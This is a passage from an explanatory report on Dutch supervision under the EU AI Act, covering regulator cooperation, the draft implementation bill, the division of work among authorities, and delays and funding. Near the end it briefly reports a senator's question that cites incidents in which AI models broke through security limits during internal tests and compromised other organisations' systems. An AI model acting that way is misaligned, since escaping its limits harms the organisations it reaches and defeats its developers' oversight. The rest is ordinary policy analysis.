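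The AP, as the proposed market surveillance authority for education, could order the producer to recall and repair the system. It could also restrict the system's sale and use until the producer has repaired it. Under the Act's definition, as printed by Osborne Clarke, a recall can mean returning a system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. A software recall could affect every school on the same day.

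The regulators wrote that schools would then be unable to use the system for assessment, which could have serious consequences for education. Teachers might have to mark large amounts of work themselves. If the recall came shortly before schools decided which pupils could move up a year, they might have no time to arrange another test. But if schools kept using the system, some pupils could continue to receive unfairly low marks, and a mark may determine which courses they can take.

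The AP would know most about the fault, and the Education Inspectorate would know what schools could cope with. They would have to agree on when the restrictions should start and whether schools could use the system for a little longer under conditions, such as a teacher checking each result. They would also have to agree on who informs the schools and what should happen to marks pupils have already received. These decisions would depend on the fault. A system that gives all pupils slightly low scores leaves more time for an orderly replacement than one that disadvantages pupils from a particular ethnic group.

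The regulators described this example in less detail. They asked for an intervention that would keep education going while the authorities controlled, corrected or ended the harm. The two bodies would therefore need to talk before the AP issues an order. But the AP may have learned of the fault from confidential company documents, and the inspectorate may hold complaints from schools that it cannot freely pass on.

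### The legal basis for cooperation

The AI Act and the EU's market surveillance rules contain principles for cooperation between market surveillance authorities and fundamental-rights authorities. The Education Inspectorate is neither, nor are other sector regulators whose knowledge the AP would need. In their advice, the regulators therefore asked the government to include a basis for cooperation with these bodies in the implementation act.

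They wanted the act to enable one multilateral agreement between all the regulators involved. It would specify when they inform each other about incidents, risks and investigations, how they interpret the terms in the AI Act, and what they do when several have powers in the same case. They could also use it to share staff, costs and research facilities. Companies would mainly benefit from fewer duplicate requests for information and fewer separate interventions over the same problem.

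Two regulators could add their own agreement where they needed more detailed rules. The AP and the Education Inspectorate, for instance, could agree on what to do before a recall that affects schools. The regulators preferred agreements to detailed legislation because they could change them as they gained experience and as new European rules appeared. But an independent regulator may be unwilling to accept a commitment that limits its own decisions, even if it has a general duty to cooperate.

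An agreement also cannot remove a legal ban on sharing information. The regulators asked for a broad legal basis that would let them all share necessary information while protecting personal data, trade secrets and intellectual property. The AP could then warn the Education Inspectorate about a faulty test, and the inspectorate could pass on what it heard from schools. Financial law would still limit what the AFM and DNB could disclose. Companies may reasonably worry about a broad rule, since the AP might hold their source code. But the Education Inspectorate would rarely need that code to help schools prepare for a recall.

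Finally, the regulators wanted the law to make the AP and the RDI jointly responsible for the coordination they had proposed in the first letter. The two would also set up the process for reaching the agreements. The draft bill, *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, later included provisions on cooperation, information sharing and coordination.

Each member state has one representative on the European AI Board, but many Dutch authorities would have an interest in its discussions. The regulators proposed a national secretariat with a legal basis, in which the AP and the RDI would prepare the Dutch contribution on behalf of all these authorities. Sector regulators would take part where appropriate. The regulators could not yet give complete advice on this because it was unclear how the Board would relate to its subgroups and to the existing European groups of market surveillance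 authorities.

### What the letter left open

The most difficult open question was how to resolve disagreements between independent regulators. In the school example, the AP might want to stop the system immediately, while the Education Inspectorate might want to wait until the end of the school year. The regulators proposed including a procedure for such disagreements in the multilateral agreement, but did not say who would make the final decision. They noted that any solution had to respect their different legal positions. For example, a minister could not simply decide for both, because the AP is independent.

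The most workable rule is probably for the authority with the formal power to decide after consulting the other and explaining its reasons. This would fit the first letter, in which the competent market surveillance authority kept final responsibility. But the Education Inspectorate would then have no veto over a decision that could disrupt nearly every secondary school. The regulators planned to practise with cases before settling on a form of cooperation, which seems a better way to find such problems than drafting the agreement first.

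The regulators also postponed decisions on how to handle incident reports, on other reporting duties and on the details of the secretariat. Under the Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to someone's health and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory school test could be a serious incident.

The AI Act defines critical infrastructure more narrowly than two other EU laws, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity and the CER directive on the resilience of essential services. As a result, some organisations that count as critical under those laws can use AI without meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The regulators wanted to decide with the ministries how to deal with this difference during the drafting of the implementation act.

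Nobody knew how many people the work would require. The product laws listed in Annex I use different terms from the AI Act for the companies involved, so the authorities could not tell how many companies each would have to supervise. The regulators gave no overall cost estimate. Each first had to assess whether it could carry out and enforce its new tasks.

The regulators nevertheless asked again for authorities to be appointed quickly, especially for the bans. They also asked the government to prioritise notifying the Commission of the fundamental-rights authorities that same month and creating the legal basis for cooperation.

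As in their second letter, the regulators wrote that the plan could work only if everyone involved, including the sector regulators, had enough staff and money. The AP's total budget will fall by 3.1 million euros to 56.8 million in 2027, as Monterie reported in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (2026). If the Education Inspectorate has no staff for this work either, the AP may have to decide on a recall without knowing how it would affect schools.

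## The government's response, 2024–2026

The government acted quickly on one of the regulators' requests. By 19 November 2024, twelve days after the final letter, it had a provisional list of the Dutch fundamental-rights authorities. The AP and the RDI had proposed at least two, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and the AP itself. The *Lijst met vastgestelde autoriteiten ter bescherming van de grondrechten* (2024) contains six: those two, the procurator general at the Supreme Court, the chair of the Council of State's judicial division (the highest general administrative court), and the boards of two specialised appeal courts.

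These four are on the list because EU data protection law does not let data protection authorities supervise the judicial work of courts. If a judge's software mishandled personal data in a pending case, one of the four would have to step in instead of the AP. The list has had little practical effect so far because it gives the listed bodies access to documentation on Annex III systems that developers do not have to keep until December 2027.

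### The delay

Choosing the market surveillance authorities took much longer. The Netherlands had not designated any by the EU deadline of 2 August 2025. In September 2025 the government promised to inform parliament once the cabinet had decided, and in March 2026 the AP called for faster progress. The cabinet presented its plan on 20 April 2026, along with a draft implementation act that was open for public comment for six weeks.

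The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026) told parliament that the cabinet had wanted to design the supervision carefully and had accepted that the Dutch act would come later than EU law requires. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the cabinet had known nearly the whole design for seventeen months. Still, turning the design into law took real work, since the draft has to amend several existing product laws and the cabinet also needed a new solution for the courts.

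The consultation was optional. In a note on the decision, the ministry's Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering wrote that bills that implement EU law do not need one, but that public interest in AI made it desirable. The consultation probably added little delay, since the compulsory reviews of the bill took place at the same time.

### Where the plan departs from the advice

The cabinet wrote that it had largely adopted the advice. In Security Management, AP chair Aleid Wolfsen welcomed the bill and considered the advice almost completely adopted. The cabinet left the main division of work almost unchanged, so both descriptions are fair on that point.

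The exceptions for financial institutions can look like changes by the cabinet, because the second letter had given all the bans to the AP. But the regulators had already proposed these exceptions in their final letter. The real differences are smaller, and some of them appear only in the text of the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, the draft bill:

| Subject | Final advice | Cabinet letter | Draft bill |
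|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the courts | AP | Procurator general and chair of the judicial division | Same as the letter |
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation, for financial institutions | AFM | AFM | AP, AFM and DNB named for all bans; a ministerial regulation will divide them |
| Transparency of financial institutions | AFM and DNB; AP for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | AFM and DNB | AFM, without DNB |
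| Cooperation agreement | All regulators involved | Agreements with sector regulators expected | Compulsory only for authorities with a role under the AI Act |
| National secretariat for the AI Board | Legal basis requested | Not mentioned | No provision |

The regulators had wanted the RDI to have separate powers over AI that crosses product domains, but the cabinet letter does not mention them. Each product authority would act under its existing powers, so the authorities would have to settle cross-domain cases among themselves.

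Two new authorities for the courts bring the total from eight to ten. The procurator general would supervise high-risk AI in the ordinary courts, the Supreme Court and the two specialised appeal courts. The chair of the Council of State's judicial division would supervise that division's own systems. No outside body could then interfere with a judge's work by ordering the withdrawal of a system, which solves the problem the regulators had left for further study.

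Supervision under this solution would be weak, however. The chair would be checking AI in their own court. The bill also excludes both authorities from its chapter on investigation and enforcement, so they could not impose the fines and orders available to other authorities. They would still have the right under the AI Act to see a developer's documentation. A procurator general who found that a research tool gave judges unreliable summaries of case law would probably have to persuade the courts to stop using it.

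The draft also seems to leave a gap. Annex III covers similar AI for arbitration and other out-of-court dispute resolution, but the two designations cover only the courts' systems. The AP's role in this field is limited to elections and other democratic processes.

Under the cabinet's plan, the RDI becomes the single point of contact for questions from the Commission, companies and citizens about Dutch supervision. The draft bill names the Minister of Economic Affairs instead. The two texts are compatible because the RDI is part of the ministry and exercises powers that formally belong to the minister. For the same reason, the bill names two ministers for critical infrastructure where the letter names the RDI and the ILT.

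The legal form does matter for coordination, which the bill assigns jointly to the minister and the AP. The bill also lets the minister set policy rules on how the AP applies the chapters on cooperation and the sandbox, except for AI in policing, migration and other fields where the AI Act requires extra independence. The minister would therefore have some say over how the AP does its part of the coordination.

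### A separate board member at the AP

The AP had promised to keep its AI Act work separate from data protection. The cabinet wants to write this into law and go further. The AP would have to put one board member, who may not be the chair, in charge of its tasks under the implementation act. A board decision on these tasks would be valid only if that member had voted for it. The AP would also have to separate the staff who do this work from its other staff, except for support services.

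This reduces the risk that the board will treat every AI case as a privacy case. Similarly, under the bill, the AP's advisory council would also advise on health, safety and support for innovation.

But the board cannot take a decision without the responsible member's vote. If that member opposed an order to repair a discriminatory test, for example, the order would fail even if the other members supported it. The member could not impose an order against the wishes of the other members, so this makes it easier to block action than to take it. The arrangement has less effect in cases that involve personal data, because the board could still act under data protection law without that member's consent.

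### What the bill adds to the AI Act

The government aimed for a "pure and low-burden" implementation and, according to Conventus Law, did not use the AI Act's limited room for extra national requirements. The bill mostly covers how authorities work together, what they may do in an investigation and how they can punish offenders.

**Cooperation.** The regulators had asked for a legal basis for one agreement between everyone involved. The bill requires the market surveillance and notifying authorities to conclude and publish a cooperation protocol, which must include arrangements for interpreting the AI Act's terms as uniformly as possible. These authorities may share information with each other when their work under the Act requires it. Fundamental-rights authorities must make their own agreements with them where necessary.

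Sector regulators, such as the Education Inspectorate, are not part of the compulsory protocol. The bill allows a market surveillance authority to exchange information with them only if a ministerial regulation names both bodies and the exchange is necessary for their tasks. In the regulators' example of a faulty test used by nearly every school, the AP could warn the inspectorate only after the minister had named both in the regulation. The bill does not require the two to agree beforehand on how to handle a recall. They can do so voluntarily, and the cabinet expects such agreements, but the regulators had asked for more.

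The chapter on cooperation also lacks a procedure for disagreements. How to settle them was the most difficult question the final letter had left open. The AP and the minister can help other authorities with knowledge and infrastructure but cannot tell them how to decide a case.

**Investigations.** Inspectors could use a false identity to obtain or access an AI system. An AP inspector might, for example, pose as an employer to try out recruitment software without the developer knowing who is testing it. Inspectors would have to record why this was necessary and what they did. They could also enter a home without the resident's consent, but only with permission from an examining magistrate.

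If an AI system poses a serious risk and no other measure works, an authority could order whoever controls a website or app to remove content, restrict access or show users a warning. Such an order could help when a developer outside the EU ignores the AP but a Dutch company hosts the service. The authority would again need a magistrate's permission, and the bill rules out orders to block or filter internet traffic.

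The bill lets the authorities impose fines up to the maximums in the AI Act. A company that violates one of the Act's bans can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other duties, including transparency, the maximum is 15 million euros or 3 percent. Lower limits apply to small companies. The authorities could also charge companies for the cost of using their powers, at rates the minister sets.

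The cabinet chose a single regulatory sandbox for all sectors, run jointly by the market surveillance authorities. As the regulators had advised, a developer would work with the authority that would later supervise the system. The authorities would give legal and technical advice but no computing infrastructure or data, and they could not suspend any rules. If a developer wanted to reuse personal data, the AP would advise on whether the AI Act's conditions allowed it.

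A single sandbox is convenient for a developer whose product spans several fields, but it does not guarantee equal access. Each authority may limit the capacity it provides and refuse applications beyond that limit, and an authority with few AI specialists could set a very low one.

### Objections from the AFM and parliament

All intended market surveillance authorities had to test whether they could carry out the bill. The AFM's *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), dated 11 June, calls the bill workable under certain conditions but objects to the division of work with DNB.

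Under the draft, DNB and the AFM would each supervise high-risk AI at the institutions they license. DNB would check a bank's credit-scoring system, for example, and the AFM a similar system at a lender with an AFM licence. The AFM would also supervise compliance with the transparency obligations and some of the bans at the banks, insurers and pension funds that DNB licenses. If a bank's chatbot misled a customer, the AFM might have to deal with a violation caused by a system that DNB supervised.

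The AFM argues that the AI Act mainly protects individuals, which is the AFM's job, whereas DNB guards the soundness of financial institutions. It wants both to supervise the bans and the high-risk rules, each from its own perspective. The argument about individuals is persuasive, since a credit-scoring system that discriminates harms rejected applicants even if the bank remains sound. But the AFM's proposal would have two supervisors overseeing the same system, and the regulators had followed the default for the financial sector partly to avoid conflicting interpretations. It would be simpler to have the AFM supervise the high-risk rules at banks too and require it to consult DNB.

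The AFM also noticed that the bill contains no rules on publishing warnings, measures and sanctions, and concluded that it could not make them public. This seems a serious omission, because the AFM could fine a lender for using a manipulative chatbot but could not warn customers who were still using the chatbot. The AFM asked to keep the stricter confidentiality rules of financial law and to be able to use what it learns under the AI Act in its other supervision.

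The AFM had budgeted four full-time positions for the work and now considers this too few. It licenses about 6,600 firms, most of them advisers and brokers, and would also have some duties at about 340 institutions licensed by DNB. Nobody knows how many of these firms use AI that falls under the Act. The AFM expects to fit the extra staff into its existing budget but cannot yet estimate its IT costs, including the cost of a reporting point for serious incidents.

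Members of parliament asked more general questions. The vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026) collects those of five parties. The liberal VVD thought the cabinet had described the division among ten authorities without justifying it. This is a little harsh, since the cabinet did give reasons: companies would keep dealing with regulators they know, and the AP would take the fields with no obvious regulator. D66, the Christian democratic CDA and the right-wing JA21 asked how the authorities would avoid interpreting the Act differently.

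JA21 also asked which authority leads when powers overlap and how the coordinators can enforce coordination. Judging by the draft, no authority leads automatically and the coordinators cannot enforce coordination, so the quality of the cooperation protocol is very important.

The CDA doubted whether the AP could handle its new tasks, and the left-wing PRO feared that the regulator would have to neglect its existing work. The VVD and PRO asked whether the Commission might take action against the Netherlands over the delay.

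### What authorities can enforce without the act

Companies must comply with the AI Act even though the Dutch implementation act is not yet in force. On 2 August 2026 the new transparency requirements took effect and the Commission began enforcing the AI Act (Monterie, 2026, *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen*). But the Dutch market surveillance authorities will have neither the formal task nor the powers to enforce the AI Act until the implementation act is in force. The AFM confirmed that this applies to its own work.

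Data protection law and consumer law cover some of the gap, but no Dutch authority can yet fine a municipality or its chatbot supplier under the AI Act if the chatbot does not tell residents that they are talking to a machine. The regulators' most urgent request was for authorities to enforce the Act's bans, which are now among the rules that have gone longest without an authority.

The delay has harmed supervision of high-risk AI less, because the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the AP is already telling organisations to prepare for the test that, from that month, some of them must carry out before using high-risk AI.

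The bill also needs more work because of the amendment. The draft still changes Dutch product law to cover AI in machinery, although the EU has since removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope.

In September 2026, Senator Nicolaï asked the government which Dutch and European bodies could detect, investigate and stop an AI system that became dangerous through its own behaviour (*Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)*, 2026). The senator cited incidents in which OpenAI models broke through security limits during internal tests and compromised other organisations' systems. The Dutch plan offers little help with such incidents because it divides supervision by product and field of use, and a model its developer is still testing may not yet be part of a product or in use in any field. The Commission also supervises general-purpose models.

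### The bill and its funding in December 2026

After the consultation, the ministry planned to put a revised bill to the cabinet around the summer of 2026 and then send it to the Council of State, which advises on all bills. The Council's advice normally becomes public only when a bill goes to parliament, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether this bill has reached the Council. Parliament does not appear to have received the bill by early December.

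Funding may delay the bill further. The cabinet wrote in April that it could submit the bill only once all the funding was in place. The authorities were still working out what their new tasks would cost, and the cabinet was considering both extra money and shifting priorities within existing budgets. D66 and PRO warned that shifting priorities could harm the regulators' current work. This is a particular risk for the AP, which is about to receive its largest new task while its total budget falls.

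On 17 November 2026, El Boujdaini, Kathmann and Zwinkels pointed out in a motion, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s* (El Boujdaini and Kathmann, 2026), that the government had reserved no money for equipping the authorities from 2028, although the AI Act requires member states to give them enough. They ask the government to find out what supervision needs and to inform parliament before the spring budget memorandum of 2027. The motion would not itself provide any money. The regulators had been making much the same request since their first letter.

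If the cabinet waits for that memorandum to fund the bill, both houses of parliament will have only about half a year to pass it before the duties for Annex III systems begin. The authorities would also have to recruit AI specialists in that period without knowing exactly when their powers will start.
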